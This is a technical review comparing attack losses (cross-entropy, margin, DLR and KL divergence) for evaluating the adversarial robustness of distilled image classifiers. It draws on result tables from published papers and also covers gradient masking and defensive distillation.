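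*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) explains why cross-entropy can work well in training but fail in an attack. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. Lowering this bound in training forces the error down, but raising it in an attack need not raise the error. The paper concludes that the attacker and defender should optimise different quantities. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the argument. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) has to address the same gap in a proof about robustness. It defines a successful attack by the margin, finds no simple formula linking that definition to cross-entropy, and so relies on the lowest cross-entropy of any successful attack.

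Robey and colleagues also give an example with a linear classifier. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three logits, −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The first class is correct, the original input is (0, −1), and the attacker may move it a straight-line distance of 0.8.

- Maximising cross-entropy moves x₂ up by 0.8. The logits become (0.2, 0, 0), which is still a right answer.
- Maximising the margin moves both inputs up by about 0.57. The logits become (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), and the classifier chooses the third class.

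Cross-entropy is 0.97 at the right answer and 0.92 at the wrong one. This is because each wrong class pulls in proportion to its probability in the gradient s − y. The second and third classes start equally likely and pull x₁ in opposite directions, so their pulls cancel.

This example depends on the budget being a circle. Most work on distilled image classifiers instead limits the change to each input separately. With a limit of 0.8 per input, maximising cross-entropy would move both inputs fully and find the error. But a per-pixel budget doesn't always remove the problem. For example, one pixel value could move through its permitted range while the student's logits move in a straight line from those of the spread-out output to those of the fooled one. At the original image, halfway along, the student is right and gives the correct class a probability of 0.45. The student makes an error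 at one end of the range, but cross-entropy is highest at the other.

Cross-entropy can mislead a perfect optimiser only on images where every available error has a small margin. With K classes, a correct prediction has cross-entropy of at most ln K, while an error with margin m has at least ln(1 + eᵐ). The error must therefore have the higher cross-entropy when m exceeds ln(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 4.6 for a hundred. Errors below this threshold matter more for students whose logits lie close together and for datasets with many classes.

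Temperature changes this limit. Doubling the logits, equivalent to setting the temperature to 0.5, puts the table's outputs in the right order, with 0.81 for the fooled student and 0.75 for the spread-out one. Low temperatures make cross-entropy depend mostly on the leading wrong class, as the margin loss does. High temperatures make it depend on the average over all wrong classes, which rewards spread-out outputs. An evaluator should therefore leave a high distillation temperature out of the attack, even if the method used one in training. At very low temperatures, however, gradients can round to zero.

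### Margin losses

The margin loss is positive exactly when the student errs, so it ranks every error above every right answer, including those in the table. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) point out that its highest value must be positive if an adversarial example exists. Robey and colleagues also prove that, for any classifier, there is no error to find if the largest margin over all wrong classes and permitted perturbations isn't positive.

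That guarantee is about the true maximum, which PGD may not reach. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) show that PGD can miss it even with a linear classifier and a single input value. In their example, one wrong class gains on the true class as the input rises but can't overtake it within the perturbation budget, while another overtakes it as the input falls. The margin loss compares the true class with whichever wrong class scores highest, so a run that starts above the original input raises it further and finds no error. With two random starts, the attack finds the error 75% of the time.

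The remedy is to give each wrong class its own run, maximising that class's logit minus the true class's logit. Gowal and colleagues compared the two approaches on a million random three-class linear problems. When an error existed, the ordinary margin attack with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, while one run per class always found one. The ordinary attack did worst, at 92.39%, when the attack could reach only one wrong class. This tends to be the case for good classifiers, so the difference may matter more for robust students than the overall average suggests.

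Gowal and colleagues prove that one run per wrong class finds the best attack for linear models with the usual kinds of perturbation budget. They don't prove this for deep networks, and they can construct cases where the ordinary attack does better. The number of runs also grows with the number of classes, from nine per image on CIFAR-10 to 99 on CIFAR-100, although an evaluator can limit the runs to the few highest-scoring wrong classes.

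### The DLR loss

The margin loss grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. Multiplying all of a student's logits by ten changes none of its answers, but it multiplies every margin by ten. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that depends on nothing except what determines the answer, and proposed the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(true-class logit − highest wrong-class logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

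The DLR loss is a ratio of two differences between logits. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither difference. Multiplying every logit by a positive number scales both differences by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Dividing the logits by a temperature scales them in this way, so temperature has no effect on the DLR loss.

In the earlier cat example, the student's logits on the original image were 2, 1 and 0. Doubling them gives:

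| Logits | Label cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.41 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.14 | −2 | −0.5 |

DLR lies between −1 and 0 when the student is right and is positive when it is wrong, so if any allowed input causes an error, DLR is highest at an input that does. Among correct outputs, a higher value doesn't always mean the student is closer to an error. In the three-class example, both correct outputs score −1, the lowest possible value, although the spread-out student is much easier to fool than the confident one. A correct output scores −1 whenever the second- and third-ranked classes tie. Croce and Hein designed the denominator to favour points where one wrong class scores well above the other wrong classes and close to the true class.

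The targeted version aims at one chosen class t:

Targeted DLR = −(true-class logit − logit of t) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits).

The denominator has to change because t may be the third-ranked class. With the original denominator, the ratio would then equal −1 whenever the student classified the input correctly, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. The targeted version needs at least four classes, one more than the original.

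Scale can matter even when consistency isn't in doubt. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) tested one model with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the image with any other. Even after extensive tuning, a cross-entropy attack didn't bring accuracy to zero, and the study switched to a modified DLR loss. With that budget, the image that maximizes cross-entropy is almost certainly misclassified, so the attack more likely failed because the search couldn't follow the gradients.

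### Same-input divergence

With same-input divergence, the teacher's output also changes during the attack. If a perturbation brings both networks' outputs to (0.45, 0.50, 0.05), both are wrong but the divergence is zero, its minimum, so an attacker maximising this loss would move away from that perturbation. Such shared errors may be common, because perturbations made against a student often change its teacher's output as well.

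The loss can also rise without any change in the student's output. Suppose the student's output stays at (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), which gives the correct class, while the perturbation moves the teacher's output to (0.10, 0.85, 0.05). KL(teacher ‖ student) is then 0.58, even though the attack has fooled only the teacher.

Huang and colleagues argue that AdaAD can search a larger area during training because its points are "not necessarily adversarial". When they raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255, AdaAD students kept almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, while students trained with ARD, RSLAD and the other methods they compared fell below 60%. One would expect this if AdaAD's points were milder than those from other training attacks. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attack loss, because AdaAD also gives the student a different target on those points.

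### Images the teacher gets wrong

Even a good robust teacher makes mistakes without an attack. Zi and colleagues' teachers correctly classified 84.92% of unaltered images on CIFAR-10 and only 60.86% on CIFAR-100.

Clean-teacher divergence works against the attacker when the teacher misclassifies the clean image and the student classifies it correctly. Suppose the teacher's clean output q is (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), the student's output s is (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), and the first class is correct. The gradient with respect to the student's logits, s − q, is (0.25, −0.25, 0), so the attack makes the student more confident in the right answer. If the student matched the teacher's output instead, the attack would succeed, but the divergence would be zero. The cross-entropy gradient, (−0.45, 0.40, 0.05), lowers the correct class's logit and raises the other two.

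If the student shares the teacher's mistake on the original image, moving the student's output away from the teacher's may correct it. The evaluation must still count that image as an error, since a perturbation of zero is within the budget. Gowal and colleagues' version of PGD does this by treating the original image as the best attack so far, checking after every step whether the model is wrong, and keeping any error it finds. The same check keeps errors found partway through an attack, even if later steps increase the loss but make the model's prediction correct again.

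Huang and colleagues consider it undesirable to distil from a teacher on inputs it gets wrong, so they combine AdaAD with IAD to make the student rely less on the teacher. An evaluator can avoid the teacher's errors more easily by using the labels that come with the test images.

### What the order of the arguments changes

The order of KL's arguments also changes the gradient that an attack follows. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, prove that KL(P ‖ R) has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses:

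- A cross-entropy with soft labels, −(sum of Pᵢ ln Rᵢ), which moves only the logits behind R.
- A weighted squared error, which moves only the logits behind P. For each pair of classes, it compares the gap between their logits in one network with the same gap in the other, and weights the squared difference by the product of the two classes' probabilities under P.

When a fixed teacher comes first, as in KL(q ‖ s), only the cross-entropy part reaches the student. This gives the gradient s − q. When the student comes first, as in KL(s ‖ q), only the squared error reaches it, and the gradient for class i becomes

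sᵢ · [ln(sᵢ / qᵢ) − KL(s ‖ q)].

Because of the factor sᵢ, classes to which the student assigns low probability contribute little to the gradient. The whole gradient also shrinks as the student's probability for any one class approaches 1. For the confident output in the three-class example, the student-first gradient is (0.07, −0.04, −0.02), compared with (0.48, −0.44, −0.04) when the teacher comes first. Both attacks push towards the right answer, but the student-first gradient is much smaller.

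When the teacher comes first in the divergence, the weights are the teacher's probabilities instead. *Balance Divergence for Knowledge Distillation* (2025) observes that training with the divergence in this order tends to neglect classes to which the teacher gives almost no probability, and adds the reverse divergence to compensate.

Putting the student first in the KL divergence doesn't make the loss consistently higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In the three-class example, KL(s ‖ q) is 0.61 for the confident right answer and 0.005 for the fooled one. But this order does limit the loss on right answers, which the teacher-first order doesn't. With this teacher output, no right answer can have a loss above 1.15, so any higher value must be an error.

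Same-input divergence uses both parts at once if the attacker differentiates through both networks. The order of the arguments determines which part moves the student and which moves the teacher.

Cui and colleagues found that letting the squared-error part reach the student as well during training raised an ordinary distilled student's ImageNet accuracy from 71.03% to 71.80%. This suggests that the part missing from teacher-first KL carries useful information for a student. It does not show whether an attack would find more errors if its loss included that part.

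### The case for attacking with divergence anyway

Divergence is smooth in the logits, whereas the gradient of a margin loss jumps whenever the highest-scoring wrong class changes. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that using the margin loss in the training attack caused noticeable gradient masking, and that cross-entropy reduced the resulting drop in robustness. This is a reason to train with a smooth loss, but a weaker reason to evaluate with divergence, since label cross-entropy is just as smooth, also takes every class into account, and always lowers the true class's probability.

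Another reason to attack with teacher divergence is that methods such as RSLAD were designed around it. However, Tramèr and colleagues advise evaluators to attack the full defence and avoid unnecessary loss terms. Here the full defence is the student alone, because nobody deploys the teacher with it.

An attacker can also minimise divergence, moving the student towards a chosen wrong answer instead of away from the right one. A perfect match is then always an error. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar attack against a defence that tried to detect adversarial inputs. They minimised the squared distance between the model's logits on the attacked image and its logits on an ordinary image from another class, and this fooled the classifier every time. They warn that such matching is difficult against adversarially trained models, which many distilled students resemble.

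The best reason to include a divergence attack is that it may find errors other losses miss. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses and concluded that none was reliable enough alone. The margin loss was the most reliable on average, but cross-entropy beat it on some models. Switching between losses during a run made the attack stronger, typically by a little over one percentage point. The comparison didn't include a teacher-based loss, so the benefit of adding one is plausible but untested there. Adding one is safe as long as the evaluator counts an image as broken when any attack makes the student wrong, because a useless attack then only adds computing time.

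## How strong each loss has proved on distilled students

The main results for RSLAD, AdaAD and the newer distillation methods covered here do not compare teacher divergence with label cross-entropy as attacks on the same finished students, so they do not show which finds more errors. Someone may have run that comparison elsewhere. The papers do compare cross-entropy with margin losses on the same students, and that evidence is reasonably good.

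### Evidence from attacks that use the teacher

Lee, Cho and Kim (2023) came closest to a direct test in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*. They propose IGDM (Indirect Gradient Distillation Module), an extra training term that makes the student's output respond to changes in the image as the teacher's does. To check how well the two networks matched, they ran 20-step attacks on trained CIFAR-100 students, using the loss from each method's own training attack: cross-entropy for ARD, clean-teacher divergence for RSLAD and same-input divergence for AdaAD.

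The reported results measure the distance between the student's and teacher's outputs, not the student's accuracy. With one teacher, the AdaAD student was further from the teacher than the RSLAD student was (0.253 against 0.238), but it was more accurate under AutoAttack (28.06% against 26.76%). The distances can't rank the losses because each student was attacked with only one of them, and AdaAD's loss is the one designed to find disagreement between student and teacher.

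Several papers also swap the loss inside the training attack and then evaluate all the resulting students in the same way. These experiments are easy to mistake for comparisons of evaluation attacks:

- Zi and colleagues trained ARD for 300 epochs, as long as RSLAD, and got 49.70% under AutoAttack. Changing only the training attack, from cross-entropy to clean-teacher divergence, raised this to 50.35%. The full RSLAD method reached 51.49%.
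- In another of their experiments, the student's target was the teacher's output on the perturbed image. Changing the training attack from clean-teacher to same-input divergence lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 51.26% to 49.83%.
- Lee and colleagues replaced AdaAD's training attack with a PGD attack on the student alone. With three different teachers, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by between 1.2 and 3.5 points.

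The first and third results support using teacher-based losses for training, but they don't show that these losses would find more errors in a trained student.

### Cross-entropy and margin losses on the same students

The cleanest comparison comes from Zi and colleagues' main results. They attacked each network with two versions of PGD, PGD-SAT and PGD-TRADES, and with a version of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack that uses PGD to increase a margin loss. All three attacks took 20 steps with a budget of 8/255. The results below are for ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10.

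| Training method | PGD-SAT | PGD-TRADES | CW | AutoAttack | Drop from PGD-SAT to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.11% | 51.11% | 48.67% | 45.83% | 3.28 |
| TRADES | 52.66% | 53.68% | 50.58% | 49.23% | 3.43 |
| ARD | 52.05% | 54.20% | 51.22% | 49.19% | 2.86 |
| IAD | 52.21% | 54.18% | 51.25% | 49.10% | 3.11 |
| RSLAD | 54.24% | 55.94% | 53.30% | 51.49% | 2.75 |

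PGD-TRADES probably uses cross-entropy, even though TRADES maximises KL divergence in training. Zi and colleagues don't name the loss, but they describe both versions as PGD attacks that differ in hyperparameters such as step size, which suggests that both use cross-entropy. The PGD-TRADES column therefore shouldn't be used as evidence about divergence.

Changing an attack's settings affects measured accuracy about as much as changing its loss. PGD-TRADES, which uses the same loss as PGD-SAT with different settings, left accuracy 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than PGD-SAT did, while CW left it 0.4 to 2.1 points lower. The settings also changed a ranking, with TRADES beating ARD by 0.61 points under PGD-SAT but losing to it by 0.52 under PGD-TRADES.

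Zi and colleagues ran the same attacks on CIFAR-100 and on a second small network, MobileNetV2, bringing the total to 12 distilled students. Every student was less accurate under CW than under PGD-SAT, by an average of 0.98 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.92 on CIFAR-100.

Two CW figures elsewhere in the paper look wrong. The CIFAR-100 teacher scored 42.15% under CW but only 35.68% under the one-step attack, which should be much weaker. A ResNet-18 after 300 epochs of standard adversarial training scored 48.33% under CW and 42.42% under PGD-SAT. AutoAttack reduced the two networks' accuracy to 30.03% and 40.99%, respectively, so the CW figures are probably misprints or the result of failed attacks.

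The gap between losses was wider in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison of 43 models. They ran the same adaptive version of PGD with three losses, and average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the CW loss and 48.53% with DLR. But their models came from many kinds of published defences, and a few models on which cross-entropy does very badly can change the average a lot. The gap of one or two points in Zi and colleagues' results is a better guide to how much a margin loss strengthens an attack on a distilled student.

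The margin loss also gave no advantage in some more recent results. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* tested eight distillation methods on CIFAR-10, including its own, SAAD (Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation). With one teacher, the CW attack was weaker than 20-step PGD on six of the eight ResNet-18 students, by at most 0.25 points. With another teacher, CW was stronger on all eight, by 1.0 to 1.4 points. The 2022 study of alternating objectives found similar exceptions on other models.

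### Do distilled students lose more under AutoAttack?

If distillation made cross-entropy attacks less reliable, distilled students should lose more accuracy than other networks when AutoAttack replaces PGD. AutoAttack also searches more thoroughly and adds an attack that uses no gradients, so the switch changes more than the loss. The next table gives the drop in percentage points for students using ResNet-18, or a close variant on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). It includes results from *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The ranges cover the students in each paper's main comparison of methods. PGD settings differ between papers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

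| Source and dataset | Standard adversarial training | TRADES | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3.28 | 3.43 | 2.75–3.11 |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, two teachers | 5.18 | 3.97 | 4.05–5.38 |
| Zou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 3.05 | – | 1.77–4.93 |
| SAAD paper, CIFAR-10, two teachers | 1.49 | 2.35 | 1.38–3.82 |
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2.28 | 3.85 | 3.51–4.47 |
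| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 5.36 | 5.58–6.68 |
| Zou and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 2.94 | – | 4.07–5.36 |
| SAAD paper, CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 2.80 | 3.74–5.31 |
| SAAD paper, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.76 | 3.82 | 5.86–6.93 |

On CIFAR-10, distilled students did not consistently lose more or less than networks trained with standard adversarial training or TRADES. Zi and colleagues' students lost less than both networks. In the SAAD paper, all eight students of the more robust teacher lost more than both, but five of the eight students of the less robust teacher lost less than both. On datasets with 100 or 200 classes, the distilled students in the table always lost more than the network from standard adversarial training, and usually more than the one from TRADES. In one of Zi and colleagues' MobileNetV2 results, on CIFAR-100, ARD lost slightly less than standard adversarial training (3.60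 points against 3.62).

Distilled students often have higher accuracy under PGD, so their accuracy can drop further under AutoAttack, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. In the SAAD paper's CIFAR-100 results, ARD and TRADES had almost the same accuracy under PGD (24.97% and 25.12%), but AutoAttack lowered ARD's accuracy by 4.13 points and TRADES's by 2.80.

The CW results suggest that the loss causes much of the drop when there are many classes. In the SAAD paper, switching from PGD to CW accounts for 3.36 of the 4.61 points RSLAD loses on CIFAR-100 and 4.83 of 6.27 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it accounts for 1.10 of 2.75 with the more robust teacher and none of the 1.46 with the other. In Zi and colleagues' results, where both attacks ran for 20 steps, the switch accounts for 2.74 of 4.38 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.94 of 2.75 on CIFAR-10. This would be expected if spread-out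 outputs make cross-entropy a less effective attack loss, since outputs can spread further when there are more classes.

The teacher also seems to matter. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) used five methods to train students from each of two robust teachers. They chose the teachers by their entropy on training images that small networks consistently fail to learn robustly. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities, from 0 when one class gets all the probability to 2.30 when ten classes get equal shares. The confident teacher's entropy was 0.059 and the uncertain one's was 1.882.

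| Average over five methods | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of the confident teacher | 42.46% | 40.68% | 1.78 |
| Students of the uncertain teacher | 54.97% | 50.59% | 4.38 |

The uncertain teacher's students were much more robust, but PGD also overstated their robustness by more. An uncertain teacher gives softer targets, which probably lead students to produce the spread-out outputs that cross-entropy ranks badly.

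Overfitting could explain the same pattern. The confident teacher's students lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy between their best epoch and their last, compared with 0.53 for the others. A network trained without a teacher can also show a small gap between PGD and AutoAttack if it overfits enough. After 300 epochs of standard adversarial training, Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 42.42% under PGD-SAT and 40.99% under AutoAttack, a gap of 1.43 points. A small gap is therefore not a sign of a good defence.

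### When the attack changes the ranking

Most large differences between methods remain when the attack changes. RSLAD, for example, ranked first under all five white-box attacks that Zi and colleagues used, on both datasets and with both small networks. Smaller differences often depend on the attack. In every row below, the first method is more robust than the second under PGD but less robust under AutoAttack.

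| Source and dataset | Methods | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ARD vs standard adversarial training | 50.71% vs 49.68% | 45.78% vs 46.63% |
| Zou and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | TDARD vs standard adversarial training | 24.33% vs 23.79% | 19.60% vs 20.85% |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | RSLAD vs TRADES | 53.46% vs 53.18% | 48.66% vs 49.21% |
| SAAD paper, CIFAR-100 | IAD vs TRADES | 25.21% vs 25.12% | 21.00% vs 22.32% |
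| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | ARD with IGDM vs TRADES | 54.37% vs 49.13% | 46.52% vs 47.09% |
| Zi and colleagues, CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | TRADES vs standard adversarial training | 29.21% vs 28.33% | 24.16% vs 24.71% |

The last row involves no distillation, so reversals aren't limited to distilled students. In the other five rows, distillation does better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD but worse under AutoAttack. Several of these margins are small enough to be sampling error.

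The row from Lee and colleagues can't be dismissed this way, because a lead of 5.24 points under PGD became a deficit of 0.57. Adding IGDM to ARD raised PGD accuracy by 5.01 points, from 49.36% to 54.37%, but raised AutoAttack accuracy by only 1.20 points, from 45.32% to 46.52%. Lee and colleagues report no CW result for these students, so it isn't clear whether the difference between the two gains comes from PGD's cross-entropy loss or its weaker search.

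In 22 of the 30 rows of the same paper's CIFAR-100 results for ResNet-18, accuracy under the one-step attack is exactly 4.00 points higher than under 20-step PGD. Separate measurements would almost never produce this pattern, so at least one of the columns is unreliable. The paper's AutoAttack figures don't show the pattern.

A stronger attack can narrow a distilled student's lead or change which of two students ranks higher. In the SAAD paper's CIFAR-100 results, RSLAD's lead over TRADES shrank from 2.15 points under PGD to 0.34 under AutoAttack. In Zi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results for ResNet-18, IAD beat ARD by 0.43 points under PGD-SAT but lost to it by 0.48 under CW and 0.53 under AutoAttack. For these two students, CW, a 20-step attack with a margin loss, gave the same order as AutoAttack, an ensemble that needs much more computation.

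### Why attack names don't carry over between papers

Huang and colleagues also report accuracy under a CW attack, but their figures are close to 80%. Their AdaAD student, for example, scored 80.83% under CW and 51.37% under AutoAttack. In Zi and colleagues' paper, RSLAD scored 53.30% under CW.

The two papers ran different attacks under the same name. Zi and colleagues' version limits the change to each pixel value to 8/255 and increases the margin as far as it can. Huang and colleagues' version, which they call CW2, measures the change by its straight-line length (the L2 norm). In its standard form, this attack minimises

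(length of the change)² + c · (a penalty that falls as the margin loss rises).

The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to causing an error relative to keeping the change small. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.1. With a constant that low, the attack can reach a lower loss by leaving an image almost unchanged than by making the student misclassify it. Their AdaAD student classified 85.58% of unaltered images correctly, and CW2 reduced that by less than five points. An accuracy of 80% under a weak attack that measures the size of a change differently is little evidence of robustness at 8/255.

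*DARD* has a similar problem with targeted PGD, which pushes each image towards one chosen wrong class. DARD trains a student on perturbed images, using the average of the teacher's outputs on the clean and perturbed images as the target. TDARD is a variant that trains on clean images as well. These are the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18:

| Training method | No attack | 20-step PGD | Targeted PGD | AutoAttack |
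|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 81.33% | 49.68% | 78.42% | 46.63% |
| ARD | 84.01% | 50.71% | 76.42% | 45.78% |
| TDARD | 85.88% | 44.35% | 82.55% | 42.58% |
| DARD | 83.56% | 52.63% | 81.11% | 47.75% |

TDARD looks like the most robust student under targeted PGD but is the least robust of the four under AutoAttack. Targeted PGD aims at one wrong class per image, so it can miss errors towards the other eight, which would explain why accuracy barely falls. Zou and colleagues also average each student's clean and attacked accuracy. TDARD's average under targeted PGD is 84.22%, the highest in the comparison, because its clean accuracy is high and the attack is weak.

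They also ran the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which is usually PGD without a random start. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was almost the same under BIM and PGD for standard adversarial training (23.80% and 23.79%) and DARD (28.74% and 28.80%), but for ARD it was 21.60% under BIM and 25.61% under PGD. Removing the random start rarely lowers accuracy by four points, so one of the ARD figures may be wrong.

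### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most recent distillation papers mostly use 20-step PGD and AutoAttack at 8/255. Lee and Chung use these two in their main comparison of methods, and the SAAD paper adds the one-step attack and CW. Neither paper evaluates with an attack that uses the teacher, although the SAAD paper lists teacher-based training attacks for RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM. Hongsin Lee is the first author of both papers and of the IGDM paper, so this shows one group's practice, not necessarily the field's.

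SAAD gives more training weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain after the student's attack. The teachers chosen to test it were very robust and had produced poor students with earlier methods. The students below were trained with the more robust of the two CIFAR-10 teachers, which scores 73.71% under AutoAttack. Their figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack |
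|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 42.34% | 40.85% | 19.65% | 18.66% | 11.67% | 10.91% |
| TRADES | 48.81% | 46.46% | 25.12% | 22.32% | 17.15% | 13.33% |
| ARD | 44.48% | 41.66% | 24.97% | 20.84% | 26.62% | 19.90% |
| RSLAD | 47.17% | 44.42% | 27.27% | 22.66% | 27.69% | 21.42% |
| AdaAD | 47.16% | 44.55% | 28.00% | 23.15% | 28.80% | 22.11% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 47.56% | 44.94% | 29.68% | 24.81% | 29.02% | 22.52% |
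| SAAD | 53.39% | 50.34% | 32.71% | 27.58% | 29.95% | 23.42% |

SAAD leads under both attacks on all three datasets, so its lead doesn't depend on which attack is used. Part of that lead comes from averaging the student's weights over later epochs, which the other methods in the table don't do. With a different CIFAR-10 teacher, SAAD led AdaAD with IGDM by 5.59 points under AutoAttack, and by 2.17 once both used weight averaging.

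With a teacher that suits small students, the methods are almost tied. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.69% for SAAD, 52.55% for AdaAD with IGDM and 52.43% for AdaAD alone. Under PGD, AdaAD with IGDM was 0.03 points ahead of SAAD. Neither result is a reason to prefer one of these two methods over the other.

The SAAD paper also tested three attacks that use only the student's outputs, not its gradients. For every student, all three caused fewer errors than 20-step PGD, but they ranked some students differently from AutoAttack. RSLAD had the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the eight distilled students, at 40.57%, slightly below ARD's 40.79%. Under RayS, the strongest of the three attacks, RSLAD had higher accuracy than ARD, at 48.21% compared with 46.42%.

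In 2023, Huang and colleagues reached 54.23% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using AdaAD with a training budget of 32/255. Lee and colleagues later reached a slightly lower 54.02% by adding IGDM. The choice of teacher can change results far more than the choice between cross-entropy and a margin loss. In Lee and Chung's comparison, for example, RSLAD kept 49.86% accuracy under AutoAttack with an uncertain teacher and 38.40% with a confident one.

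Retraining can change the result even when the teacher and student are the same. Huang and colleagues reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 51.37% for AdaAD and 52.96% for AdaIAD, which combines AdaAD with IAD. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 52.47% and 52.30%, which puts AdaAD slightly ahead. Both papers used AutoAttack at the same budget, so the attack loss can't explain the reversal.

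## Check for gradients that vanish because of temperature or overconfidence

When a student is extremely confident in its prediction, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero in floating-point arithmetic, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The student then looks robust until someone attacks it with a different loss or rescales its logits. This happened with defensive distillation, an early attempt to use distillation against adversarial examples.

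### Gradient masking and its forms

Gradient masking is a condition in which a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to errors that exist. The errors are still there, so an attacker who finds them in some other way can use them. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, list several forms known from earlier work on image classifiers:

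- Shattered gradients: some step in the model, such as rounding the pixel values, has no useful derivative, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
- Stochastic gradients: the model includes random steps, so a gradient computed on one run may not suit the next.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients: the numbers become too large or too small to use.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as an incorrect estimate of the gradient during an attack. This definition includes gradients that round to zero, but excludes correctly computed gradients that still leave the attack stuck.

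### How a confident answer produces a zero gradient

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is s − y, where s is the student's vector of probabilities and y is the one-hot label. With two classes, let g be the true-class logit minus the wrong-class logit. The wrong class then has probability p = 1 / (1 + e^g), which is almost exactly e^(−g) when g is large. The gradient is −p for the true-class logit and p for the wrong-class logit.

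Most attacks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which holds positive numbers at full precision down to about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers lose digits, and those below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ round to zero.

Suppose a student is trained at temperature 30 and its logits differ by 4 after division by 30, so the original logits differ by 120. If the evaluator then runs the student at temperature 1, softmax uses the original logits. The wrong class should get a probability of e^(−120), or about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, but that is too small for the number format to represent. The computed probabilities are therefore exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient is exactly zero.

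| Logit gap | True value of e^(−gap) | Computed gradient (true class, wrong class) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | (−0.018, 0.018) |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | (0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁹) |
| 120 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | (0, 0) |

Dividing the logits by 30 brings the gap back to 4 and restores the gradient without changing any decision.

The middle row shows that rounding causes a problem at a much smaller gap. At about 17, the true-class probability rounds to 1, so its entry in the gradient becomes zero while the wrong-class entry stays nonzero. PGD still takes full-sized steps, but they can go the wrong way. For example, raising one pixel value might lower the true-class logit by 3 and the wrong-class logit by 1. This narrows the gap by 2, so the attacker should raise the pixel value. But the rounded gradient reflects only the fall in the wrong-class logit, so PGD lowers the pixel value instead.

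The margin loss avoids both problems because its gradients for the two logits it compares are always 1 and −1, however far apart those logits are. The DLR loss also avoids both problems because rescaling the logits doesn't change its value.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used distillation to make a network more robust, not smaller. Their teacher and student have the same architecture. The method has four steps:

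1. Train the teacher on the true labels with a high softmax temperature T.
2. Record the teacher's probabilities on the training images at the same temperature.
3. Train the student on those probabilities, also at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 when the student is put to use.

They tested it with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. They made 900 attempts on each network, aiming each of 100 images at all nine wrong classes and changing at most 112 input values per attempt. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10.

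| Temperature in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 1.37 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, that the one-step FGSM attack succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

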